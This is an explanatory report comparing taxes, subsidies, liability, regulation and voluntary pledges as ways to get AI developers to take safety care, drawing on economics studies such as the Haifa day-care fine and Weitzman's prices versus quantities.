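# Financial incentives for governing powerful technologies, compared with moral persuasion and regulation

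## Three ways to influence what developers build

Governments have long tried to steer technologies that could bring both great benefits and great harm, including nuclear power, industrial chemistry, vaccines, research on dangerous pathogens and now artificial intelligence (AI). They can order companies to act differently, change what a choice costs or earns, or try to persuade. Most policy mixes these approaches. In AI, rules have had most of the attention, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) describes market-based methods as missing from both the public debate and the research. That has begun to change. By July 2026, Faivre and Cen could cite a Virginia tax on the electricity that data centres use and several proposals in the US Congress in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

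### Orders, money and argument

The usual starting point is *Carrots, Sticks and Sermons* (Bemelmans-Videc, Rist and Vedung, 1998), which sorts policy instruments by how much force a government applies. Regulation, the stick, consists of binding rules. Economic means, the carrot, give people material resources or take them away. Information, the sermon, covers facts, reasoned argument and moral appeals. *Typology of Carrots, Sticks, and Sermons* (Olejniczak, Kupiec and Wojtowicz, 2025) summarises the difference between carrot and stick as one of obligation. A company can turn down a grant for safety research, but it cannot lawfully ignore a condition in its licence. By that test a tax is a carrot, because anyone who pays it may continue the taxed activity.

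Evert Vedung's opening chapter in *Carrots, Sticks and Sermons* explains why policy tools need more than two classes. The older division into incentives and penalties has no obvious place for information. It also groups taxes with punishments, even though people are punished for breaking a rule and someone who buys tobacco pays a tax without breaking one.

This report compares direct regulation, financial incentives and moral persuasion. Direct regulation means a binding order, ban, licence or standard. A financial incentive makes the money a developer gains or loses depend on what it does or what harm results. Moral persuasion works through values, information, public pledges or reputation, without legal force or payment.

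Fines are hard to place in this scheme. In *Using Instrument Typologies in Comparative Research*, Capano and Engeli compare five classifications and find that Vedung classifies sanctions as regulation, while Schneider and Ingram's 1990 scheme classifies them as incentives because people comply to avoid the loss. A fine is a financial incentive because it changes what a developer stands to lose, but it also depends on regulation because it penalizes breaking a rule.

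Legal liability, the duty to pay for harm, straddles the boundary in another way. *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis* (Cooter, 1999) distinguishes permission at a price from prohibition. If the law permits a risky activity on condition that the company compensates its victims, damages should equal the victims' loss, and the company decides whether the activity is still worth it. If the law forbids the act, damages should exceed the wrongdoer's gain, so that the act is always unprofitable. Ordinary compensation therefore works much like a tax, while the punitive damages a court may add to it in the same case work more like a fine.

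### Why a well-meaning developer may take too little care

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. The fault could have injured people in the car, and buyers who learn of such risks can switch to another carmaker. It could also have injured pedestrians, who were not customers. Companies tend to underinvest in preventing harm to outsiders because they bear little of its cost.

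Even customers are a weak check on AI companies, since few of them can judge how safe a complex model is. Care is also expensive, because it requires testing and sometimes means delaying a release or abandoning a project, and the company may lose its lead. Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, call this a collective action problem, since many companies would prefer to be careful if the others were too, but each has reason to hurry while the others hurry. They note that late entrants to a market often do better than the first, and where that is true there is less reason to race. They also assume that companies care only about profit as a worst case, not because they believe it, and warn that treating companies this way can help to make it true.

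Economists disagree about how much competition weakens good intentions. Dewatripont and Tirole (2024), in *The Morality of Markets*, argue that intense competition does not crowd out ethical conduct among profitable suppliers, though it may lower the standards of the most ethical ones. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, explain the intuition behind this result. Competition makes it harder for a scrupulous firm to win a sale, but it also lowers the profit on each sale, so the firm gives up less by being scrupulous. Ponthière and Stevens (2024), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, reply that markets transmit moral values imperfectly and that less ethical suppliers drive out highly ethical ones. The critics probably have the stronger argument in the case of AI, because the optimistic result assumes that buyers can see how much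 care a supplier takes.

Competition can also make companies more careful. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The agencies bear the cost when the chatbot gives bad advice, and competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may spend too little, because its safety work benefits every agency but the fees it negotiates with them return only part of that value. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so the finding concerns everyday failures.

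### Closing an $8 million gap

Suppose a developer can add a safety measure for $10 million, and the measure cuts the chance of a $2 billion accident by one percentage point. This reduces the expected harm to society by $20 million (1% of $2 billion), twice what the measure costs. But the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss from an accident, so its own expected saving is $2 million. Installing the measure would leave it $8 million worse off, so it declines, even without bad intentions or a miscalculation.

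A rule closes the gap by requiring the developer to install the measure. The regulator has to know that the measure exists, that it is worth more than it costs, and whether the developer has installed it. The fine also has to be large enough to deter a breach. If inspectors would catch one breach in four, the fine must exceed $32 million to outweigh the $8 million the developer saves by not installing the measure. The rule covers only this measure, so it does not help an engineer who later thinks of a better one.

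A charge on risk would reward both. Other people bear 90% of the loss, which is $18 million of expected harm for each percentage point of accident risk. If the developer must pay that amount per point, installing the measure saves it $18 million in charges and $2 million in its own expected losses, for a cost of $10 million. The authority doesn't need to know what the measure costs. If it cost $25 million, the developer would pay the charge instead, which would be the right choice because the measure would save society only $20 million. Whether charges work better than rules more generally depends on how steeply costs and harms rise. The weakness of a charge on accident risk is that there is no meter for it. Faivre and Cen note that utilities already meter a data centre's electricity and water, but that even there it is hard to separate AI use from everything else.

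With a subsidy, taxpayers cover the shortfall. Any subsidy over $8 million is enough, but the authority has to know the developer's costs and private benefits to find that figure, and the developer has a strong incentive to exaggerate the costs. Some applicants would have installed the measure anyway. If half would have, the public pays $16 million for each installation the subsidy causes.

A moral commitment needs no payment. The measure spares other people $18 million of expected loss, so a developer will install it if it values a dollar of their loss at 44 cents or more (8 divided by 18). Officials don't have to know anything, but the developer has to know the risk and keep caring that much about other people's losses while a less scrupulous rival keeps the $8 million. Outsiders who want to rely on the commitment also have to judge whether it is sincere. A government can't always add a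 payment as a safeguard, because money sometimes weakens the moral motive, an effect known as crowding out.

### Before harm, and after it

A developer pays a risk charge or collects a subsidy whether or not an accident happens, but pays damages only if one does. Either kind of incentive can close the gap in the example. Cooter calculates the damages needed from the Hand formula, a test of negligence named after an American judge, which compares the burden of a precaution (B) with the drop in the probability of an accident (p) multiplied by the liability (L). A company that minimises its costs takes the precaution when B is less than p times L, so the liability needed is about B divided by p. In Cooter's illustration, a $100 precaution that cuts the chance of a death by 0.0001 implies liability of $1 million. For the developer in the example, the liability needed is $10 million divided by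 0.01, or $1 billion. The developer already stands to lose $200 million, so the courts would have to add at least $800 million. Fully compensating the other victims would add $1.8 billion.

Waiting has an advantage because a court can see what happened instead of having to predict it. The developer has to make the prediction, and it usually knows its own system best. But the threat works only if the developer can pay. A company worth $300 million can lose no more than that, so the measure would reduce its expected losses by at most $3 million, and the company would still decline to take it.

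In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) bases the choice between liability after harm and regulation before it on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), finds that neither tool alone produces the right amount of care, because regulators know too little and liability is weaker when injurers might escape a suit or be unable to pay. Using both generally works better. Bryan and Teodoridis lean further towards liability for new technology and would keep advance restrictions for specific, foreseeable and preventable harms. They also caution against too much liability, because a developer that bears all the losses from its experiments but collects only part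 of the gains will experiment too little.

Companies are made up of people with their own incentives, though the discussion so far has treated each company as a single decision-maker. Askell and colleagues mention poor corporate governance as a source of bad decisions about risk. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date may skip a test that the shareholders would have paid for, and a charge on the company affects that manager only if someone inside passes it on. Other incentives go directly to individuals. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, list bug bounties, payments to people who find and report weaknesses in a system, and note that several AI developers offer them. A bounty can be much smaller than the harm it prevents because it only has to be worth one person's time. Moving research out of companies does not remove incentives, because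 university scientists, as Bryan and Teodoridis point out, choose projects with journals, grants and reputation in mind.

### What makes a technology powerful

The $10 million example is easy because its numbers are given. In choosing among financial incentives, moral persuasion and regulation, a technology counts as powerful when such numbers are hard to get and mistakes about them do great harm.

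The size and irreversibility of some harms are part of the case for restricting a technology rather than charging for the damage it does. Cooter asks why the law does not simply permit everything and bill people for the consequences. One answer is that money cannot make up for some losses, such as the death of a child, so damages can deter them but cannot compensate for them. An accident that kills thousands raises the same problem on a larger scale, and the defendant probably could not pay the damages. Bryan and Teodoridis cite an argument by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman that when harms are irreversible and occur together, and taxes cannot differ by industry, a government may do better to keep the technology out of high-risk sectors until its use in safer ones has shown that harm is unlikely.

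Past data is also scarce. If the safety measure cuts the risk by 0.4 of a percentage point rather than a full point, it saves society $8 million, which is less than its $10 million cost. It breaks even at half a point. Insurers have enough car crashes on record to detect differences that small, but nobody has enough data to do so for a new reactor design or for the next model from a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models). Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed.

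Fast change makes this worse, because what a regulator learns goes out of date. Bryan and Teodoridis found that the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, ran to more than 100 pages without using the words "large language model". Their nuclear example is more troubling, because the early choice lasted. In the 1950s engineers were working on dozens of reactor types. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and light water reactors went on to dominate the world's nuclear industry, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design for safety or efficiency.

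The last feature is that few people capture the benefits, which creates two problems. First, the people who profit are often not the people at risk. Faivre and Cen cite Ohio, where the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 rise in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Second, inventors do not capture the full benefit of their work, since later inventors build on it without paying. The first problem is a reason to charge developers and the second is a reason to subsidise them, and both can apply to the same company in the same year. The American government, for example, subsidised the nuclear industry's liability insurance while its licensing decisions made unfamiliar reactor designs more expensive to develop.

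## Moral persuasion and what happens when money is added

The developer in the example will install the $10 million safety measure without being ordered or paid to if the developer values a dollar of other people's losses at 44 cents or more. Companies have no conscience of their own, so anyone who wants to raise that figure has to persuade the engineers who run the tests, the managers who set the launch date, and the recruits, customers and officials whose good opinion the company needs.

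### How persuasion reaches a company

Employees' values matter most when nobody is watching. For example, no regulator will see an engineer decide whether to rerun a test that gave an odd result or mention a doubt at the launch meeting. Employees can also refuse a task, resign, or report what they know. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives its staff an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its safety policy. Employees' objections probably count more when the employees are hard to replace.

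A public pledge gives those employees something to cite in an argument. Anthropic first published its pledge, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) says the company hoped, among other things, that the policy would force it to treat important safeguards as conditions for training and launching a model, and would make that clear to its growing workforce.

Reputation puts pressure on companies from outside. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their standing affects hiring or dealings with regulators. Some of this pressure is ultimately financial. The developer in the example would install the safety measure if refusing cost it $8 million in lost recruits and contracts. But recruits and customers can only react to what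 they find out, so reputation has little effect on the engineer's unseen decision about the odd test result.

Professional norms depend on colleagues, who can judge technical work that outsiders cannot. The standard example is from genetic engineering in the 1970s, when leading biologists worried that recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together from different organisms, might be hazardous. They voluntarily stopped certain experiments and drew up safety guidelines at a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. According to *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (Kulothungan, Mohan and Gupta, 2025), laboratories around the world later adopted the resulting containment procedures, which made it easier to comply when formal rules arrived. Unlike AI developers today, the biologists lost no sales by pausing, because the biotechnology industry barely existed.

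The nearest equivalent in AI would be an industry body that tests models before release. Leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one in September 2026, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had proposed a body like the one through which American securities brokers regulate themselves.

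Persuasion is quick and cheap. The biologists didn't need a statute, and nobody had to build a meter or hire an inspector. When persuasion changes what people care about, it also influences conduct that outsiders can't measure, which rules and charges can't do.

Moral persuasion has the least effect on developers who care least about harm to others. Suppose one developer values a dollar of other people's losses at 40 cents and another values it at 5 cents. A campaign that raises both figures by 5 cents persuades the first developer to install the safety measure but doesn't change what the second does, even though the second is more likely to cause an accident.

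### What AI companies promised and did

In July 2023 seven AI companies accepted eight voluntary commitments at the White House, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. The companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

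Scores varied widely from promise to promise. All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. The average score for securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company may guard its weights well without disclosing how, and the White House created no way to check. The wording was also loose enough that the two people scoring each company disagreed at first on about a quarter of their decisions.

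The scores also cannot show what the pledges caused, which is a harder problem. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the companies that signed first were already doing much of what they pledged, while the reluctant ones signed later and did less.

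Twenty companies made a more specific promise at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each would publish a safety framework that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Eight of the twenty had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks published by AI companies against 65 criteria that they adapted from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They acknowledge that this is a severe standard for such a young field. Comparing the companies with one another is fairer, but it still shows plenty of room for improvement, since a company that copied the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would score 54%.

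The wording of the frameworks matters more than the totals. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as serious as pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can hardly break that promise, so critics have no breach to point to. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company violating its framework.

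Anthropic had the highest score of the twelve, and the history of its policy is the best available evidence on what a pledge can do. The original version committed the company to stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. To meet that commitment, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous chemical and biological content, and it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the original policy.

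Version 3, from February 2026, relaxed the approach for more capable models. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from a more ambitious list that it recommends to the whole industry. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals. The company will grade its own progress on them but does not treat them as hard commitments. In return, Anthropic now discloses more. It publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which outside experts must review in certain circumstances.

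Anthropic gives three reasons. First, its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Second, governments had moved more slowly than the company hoped, as politics turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, any company acting alone might be unable to meet the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". The company could have made the higher levels easy to comply with, but it judged that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

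This is a company's account of its own decision, and pressure from rivals may have played a larger part than it suggests. Even if the account is accurate, it shows the limit of a pledge. Anthropic kept its promise while the burden was reasonable and revised it before the most demanding part took effect, and no outsider could hold it to the earlier version. The company has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so it can revise the voluntary policy without changing that framework.

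The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is looser still. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have a way of shutting down the operations they control, including during training. They need only support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. The signers recognise the value of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation on serious incidents would help. They also state that "clear incentives" can encourage developers to put safety first, but they don't name any. The text contains no penalty or deadline.

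The list of signers has the same weakness as the White House pledge. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch government's list from a day later has nine governments and nine companies. Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed when Stanciuc (2026) reported on the agreement in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

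### The day-care fine

Adding a penalty to strengthen a loose promise can backfire. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late.

For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late pickups. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. That was about $2.70, when a month's care cost about $380. At the start of the seventeenth week the six centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting until the end of the twentieth. The other four centres never had a fine. The table gives the average number of late pickups per centre per week, calculated from the figures for each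 centre.

| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups doubled after the centres introduced the fine, and they stayed high when it ended. Most parents still came on time, though. With about 34 children in each centre and a five-day week, late pickups rose from roughly 5% of all pickups to 11%.

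Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say that their data cannot rule out either. One is that the fine gave parents information about the consequences of being late. The contract gave the closing time but no penalty for missing it, so parents might have feared that repeated lateness would lead to something serious, such as the centre expelling their child. From the fine, they could infer that the worst consequence was a small payment.

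"A Fine Is a Price" models late pickup at day-care centers as a game between an owner and entirely selfish parents. The owner is either severe, and able to expel a child, or mild, and able only to charge a fine. Parents don't know which type they face, so they keep their lateness just low enough that neither type would find it worth acting. When the owner introduces a fine, parents learn that the owner is mild. Because the extra time is worth more to them than the 10-shekel fine, they then come as late as suits them. They still know the owner is mild after the fine is withdrawn, so they have no reason to change back.

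The other explanation is that the fine changed a social norm. Before the fine, a teacher who stayed late was doing parents a favour, and people feel they should not take advantage of a favour. Once lateness had a price, parents could buy as much of it as they liked without guilt. This accounts well for the increase in lateness, but to explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, it must also assume that people keep treating something as a commodity once someone has sold it to them.

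A separate experiment by the same researchers gives the second explanation some support. They paid people 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test and promised some of them an extra 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. The people promised the smallest bonus did worst, even worse than those promised no bonus.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the design in ten centres over 18 weeks, this time recording each family separately. The economist Ariel Rubinstein had suggested changes, and the managers agreed to take his calls about the study. Lateness rose again in the six centres with a fine, and rose further after the fine ended. The largest increases came from families that had often been late before.

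That last result fits the information account better. Parents who were often late had the most to fear from an unknown punishment, so they had the most to gain from learning that it was mild. If the fine had worked mainly by removing guilt, the conscientious families should have changed the most, though perhaps they had little use for the extra time.

A survey experiment from 2020 did not reproduce the day-care effect. Online respondents read a description of the day-care situation and were randomly assigned to one of two fines or to a measure based on social norms. A second version asked about reporting income for tax. In both versions the fines reduced misconduct, with very little sign that they weakened social motives, and respondents returned to their earlier answers once the fines ended.

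The field studies deserve more weight than surveys as evidence of how people behave, because survey respondents only say what they would do, while the parents in Haifa were actually late. Both field studies come from the same two researchers, though, with six fined centres in each. They show that a small fine can backfire, but not how often it does.

### Price, distrust and autonomy

The economists Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polania-Reyes reviewed fifty experiments in 2012 and found that incentives often weaken moral motives and less often strengthen them. Their review distinguishes mechanisms that the day-care studies do not separate. A payment can change how people see a situation, so that a duty starts to look like a purchase. People can also draw conclusions from a payment about whoever introduced it. Workers who conclude that their employer expects them to cheat, for example, have less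 reason to do more than the minimum. And some people resent control and put in less effort when they feel forced, even if they agree with the aim.

The three mechanisms call for different remedies. An authority worried that people will treat a penalty as a price can explain why the conduct is wrong. It can make the penalty less insulting by directing it at proven offenders or by letting a profession adopt it for itself. To preserve autonomy, it can specify the result it wants and let the people doing the work choose the method.

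Ireland's levy on plastic bags is the usual example of a charge that strengthened a norm, because carrying a plastic bag became slightly embarrassing after the levy began. From March 2002 shops had to charge customers 15 cents for each previously free plastic bag. The economists Frank Convery, Simon McDonnell and Susana Ferreira estimated in 2007 that bag use had fallen by about 90%, and they credited extensive consultation for the levy's popularity.

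Several differences from Haifa may explain the contrast. The Irish government presented the levy as a way to reduce litter and put the proceeds into an environmental fund. Shoppers also had to ask for a bag in front of other people. The Haifa notice gave no reason except that some parents had been coming late, and the money went to the centre's owner rather than to the teacher who stayed behind.

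The Irish case is weaker evidence than it first appears that the levy strengthened a social norm. The levy was about six times what shoppers had said in an earlier survey they would pay for a bag, so the price alone could explain much of the fall in use. Bag use later rose gradually, and the government raised the levy to 22 cents in 2007, which it would hardly have needed to do if shame had been enough. Ireland never withdrew the levy, so nobody knows whether the habit would have lasted without it. The case does show that a charge can win public support and change behaviour on a large scale without the perverse result seen in Haifa.

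### From parents to developers

A company that cares only about profit has no moral motive for a fine to weaken, so the social-norms explanation doesn't apply to it. A penalty deters such a company only if it outweighs the gain from the misconduct.

The information explanation could still apply, because it assumes only self-interest. A developer facing public anger and unsettled law may fear losing access to a market or being ruined by a lawsuit. A statute that sets a modest maximum fine replaces part of that fear with an amount the company can budget for. The effect is probably weaker than in Haifa, because a large company has lawyers who can estimate what a government might do, and it usually has more to fear than the fine.

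Employees are more like the parents. Many have moral motives, and much safety work consists of effort that nobody can measure. A fine on the company affects those motives indirectly, for instance if managers begin to talk about safety as one more cost to weigh against revenue. A personal bonus for passing safety tests affects them directly, and the IQ experiment suggests that a token bonus could do harm. The experiment is only weak evidence about engineers, because its subjects answered test questions for tiny sums, while engineers have careers and colleagues to think about.

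The $10 million example shows how crowding out can raise the penalty needed. Suppose the developer's managers value a dollar of other people's losses at 50 cents. The measure spares other people $18 million in losses, which is worth $9 million to the managers, so they install it because that exceeds the $8 million shortfall. The government then introduces a $3 million penalty for not installing it. The managers come to see not installing it as something they can pay for, and their concern falls to 10 cents on the dollar. The penalty and the remaining concern now total only $4.8 million, so they stop installing the measure. The penalty would have to reach $6.2 million for them to install it again.

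In this example, a small penalty is therefore worse than none, but a large one works. Gneezy and Rustichini likewise accept that a large enough fee would reduce lateness at day care, and they note that many American centres start the year by announcing a large fee that rises with the length of the delay.

A government can set the penalty high enough to deter a developer that never cared about outsiders, which takes the full $8 million, or more if inspectors miss some breaches. That penalty is also enough for any developer whose concern it might weaken, so the government doesn't need to estimate how much concern is lost. This works only for conduct that inspectors can check. If the penalty makes engineers less willing to follow up an odd test result, raising it will not help, because nobody knows when to impose it.

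The Haifa notice called the penalty a "fine", but parents still treated it as a price, so the right label is not enough. A better notice would explain who suffers from the breach and say that paying does not buy permission to repeat it. It would also allow heavier sanctions against repeat offenders, since the families who had been late most often responded most to learning that the punishment was mild.

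Governments should also be wary of trying out a small penalty. The researchers told the principals in Haifa to explain, if parents asked, that the fine had been a limited-time trial. Parents kept coming late after it ended.

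## When a charge works better than a rule

Where inspectors can check what companies do, a government can either limit an activity or charge for it and let companies decide how much to do. The charge looked better in the $10 million example because the authority did not need to know what the safety measure cost. Economists long preferred charges in general for this reason, but Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, showed that a limit is sometimes better and gave a formula for determining when.

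### A fixed price or a fixed amount

If a regulator knew what each extra unit of cleaning would cost a factory that pollutes the air, and what it would be worth to everyone else, it could work out the best amount of cleaning and order it. It could get the same result by setting a charge on pollution that would lead the factory to choose that amount.

The results differ when the regulator is unsure of the factory's costs and has to live with its decision for a while. A limit makes the amount of pollution certain but leaves the cost open. Under a charge, the factory keeps cleaning until the next unit would cost more than the charge it avoids, so the cost of the last unit is certain but the amount of pollution isn't. Weitzman calculates the advantage of the charge over the limit as

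Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Δ is society's expected gain, in money, from using the charge instead of the limit, so the limit is better when Δ is negative. C″ is how fast the cost of one more unit of cleaning rises as the factory cleans more. B″ is how fast the benefit of one more unit changes, and it is negative because each further unit of clean air is worth less than the one before. The regulator's estimate of the cost of one more unit may be wrong, and σ² is the variance of that error (the average of its square). Whether Δ is positive or negative depends only on whether the cost of one more unit rises faster than its benefit falls.

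Suppose σ² = 4 and C″ = 2, with money in millions of dollars, and one more unit of cleaning costs either $2 million more or $2 million less than the regulator expected, with equal odds. Under a fixed charge, the factory cleans one unit less when costs are high and one unit more when they are low. This saves $1 million on average compared with cleaning the same amount every time. But the air is then sometimes dirtier than planned and sometimes cleaner, and the harm from the extra dirt outweighs the benefit of the extra cleanliness.

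If B″ = −1, that loss averages $0.5 million, so the charge is better by $0.5 million. The formula gives the same answer, 4 × (−1 + 2) / 8 = 0.5. If B″ = −6, the loss averages $3 million, so the limit is better by $2 million, and the formula gives 4 × (−6 + 2) / 8 = −2.

Charges also do badly when marginal cost is nearly flat. If C″ is 0.5 and B″ is −1, the same $2 million error moves the factory by four units instead of one, and the limit is better than the charge by $4 million. Software may be close to this case. If a developer earns about as much from its millionth user as from its thousandth, a charge per user slightly below that amount hardly restrains the release, while one slightly above it stops the release.

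### Harm that jumps at a threshold

Weitzman's example of a threshold is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. Another unit of pollution does little harm well below that amount, but near it can stop everyone from swimming there. The benefit of keeping pollution down therefore changes very fast around the threshold, which makes B″ a large negative number. If the regulator has overestimated the cost of cleaning, the charge only makes the factory clean more than it needs to. If the regulator has underestimated the cost, the factory pollutes past the threshold. A limit just below the threshold avoids that mistake.

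Emergencies are similar. Weitzman describes a rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight would attract the cheapest planes, but too few might turn up, which would be disastrous. Ordering the flights would waste some money but get the people out.

AI developers' safety frameworks also rely on thresholds, such as the point at which a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If harm rises sharply at that point, a rule against releasing such a model without safeguards is better than a charge for releasing it. But this holds only if the regulator knows roughly where the threshold is, and Anthropic's tests could not show whether its models had crossed one.

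The case for a fixed limit is weaker when nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose that crossing it would cost society $1 billion, and that it is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of 100 units of pollution. Each extra unit in that range adds a 1% chance of crossing it, or $10 million of expected harm. Expected harm rises in a straight line, so B″ is zero, and a charge of $10 million a unit does better than any fixed limit. This assumes that a 1% chance of losing $1 billion is no worse than a certain loss of $10 million. A government that would pay more than $10 million to avoid that chance would need a higher charge or a limit.

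### A charge that rises with the harm

Weitzman's case for limits assumes that the charge has a single fixed rate. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object that a government can instead publish a schedule in which the charge for each additional unit equals the harm that unit does. Economists call a tax equal to this harm a Pigouvian tax. Companies would look up what they owe in a table, as people already do with income tax.

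The objection changes the result when B″ = −6. If the charge per unit rises by $6 million with each extra unit of pollution, a $2 million error about costs changes the factory's pollution by only a quarter of a unit. The rising charge beats the limit by $0.25 million, whereas the fixed charge was worse than the limit by $2 million. When B″ = −1, the rising charge beats the limit by about $0.67 million, slightly more than the fixed charge did.

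The schedule also requires less knowledge, because the regulator needs to estimate only the harm. Choosing the best limit or fixed rate requires estimating companies' costs as well. Kaplow and Shavell point out that a limit is a crude charge, with a rate of zero up to some amount and a prohibitive rate beyond it. A regulator that is unsure of the harm can base the schedule on the harm it expects, so they also reject the common view that uncertainty about harm favours limits.

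Weitzman had already conceded that there was no reason in theory to exclude such schedules. His 1974 article leaves them out because they are expensive to draw up and hard to understand, while a single price or amount is easy to communicate. For one polluter, Kaplow and Shavell have the better argument, since a table of rates is not very complicated. Charging several polluters this way is harder because the harm from one company's extra unit of emissions depends on how much the others emit. No company knows its exact rate until the regulator has added up everyone's emissions.

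In Weitzman's analysis, having several producers favours charges for a different reason. If the producers' costs are unrelated, errors in estimating one company's costs partly cancel errors in estimating another's, and the charge shifts work to the companies that can do it at lower cost. In the case where the limit was better by $2 million, the two tools break even with three independent producers, and the charge is better by $0.25 million with four. Frontier AI probably gains little from this effect because it has few developers, and they use similar methods and chips. An unexpected rise in the cost of safety would therefore tend to affect all of them.

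Another of Weitzman's assumptions, that uncertainty about harm is unrelated to uncertainty about costs, looks doubtful for AI. Uncertainty about harm drops out of the formula only if this assumption holds. A model that turns out more capable than expected may be both more expensive to make safe and more dangerous if it isn't. A charge would then let the developer do less safety work when safety matters most. In the example with B″ = −1, the charge loses all its advantage if the covariance of the two errors (the average of their product) is 1.

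Measurement is a more basic problem. Weitzman mentions open-pit mines, where the amount of pollutant seeping into the ground is hard to measure, but an inspector can easily check whether the right equipment is installed. A rule about equipment may then be the only practical choice, whatever the slopes of the curves. Accident risk in AI is similar. No meter can record it, but an inspector can check whether a developer ran a test or restricted access to its model weights.

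### Paying for harm or following a safety rule

A government that cannot measure risk in advance can wait until harm occurs and make the developer pay for it. Shavell's four considerations apply here, and they favour different answers for different kinds of AI harm.

Liability works well when companies understand their own risks better than the government does. In Shavell's companion model, the regulator cannot tell companies apart, so it sets one standard suited to the average risk. Companies with safer products then spend too much on care, and those with more dangerous products spend too little. Under liability, each company can match its care to the harm it might cause. AI models differ widely, and a developer knows far more than any agency about how it trained its model and how the model behaved in testing.

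But a developer doesn't know everything that matters. Shavell extends the model to a case where only the company knows about one part of the potential harm and only the regulator knows about another. For example, an intelligence service may know which groups are trying to make a pathogen, while the company whose AI model could help them does not. If companies underestimate that danger, the threat of a lawsuit won't make them careful enough, and a safety rule can correct this.

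The ability to pay matters most for the largest harms. A big developer could compensate a customer for bad advice from a chatbot, but its assets are too small to cover the harm from a pandemic, which makes it "judgment-proof" for that risk. Shavell notes that this is a problem even for large firms when they can do great damage. A safety rule does not depend on the company's wealth in the same way, provided someone enforces it before the accident.

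A developer may also escape a suit. In Shavell's model, a company discounts the harm by the chance that anyone will sue. If victims would sue in one case out of four over a harm of $100 million, the company takes only the care that a harm of $25 million would justify. Suits are unlikely when victims cannot trace the harm to its source, or when many people each lose a little. Both problems are common in AI. Someone who loses money to a caller with a cloned voice may never learn which model produced the voice. An online service's records could help, but there may be none if the developer has published the model's weights.

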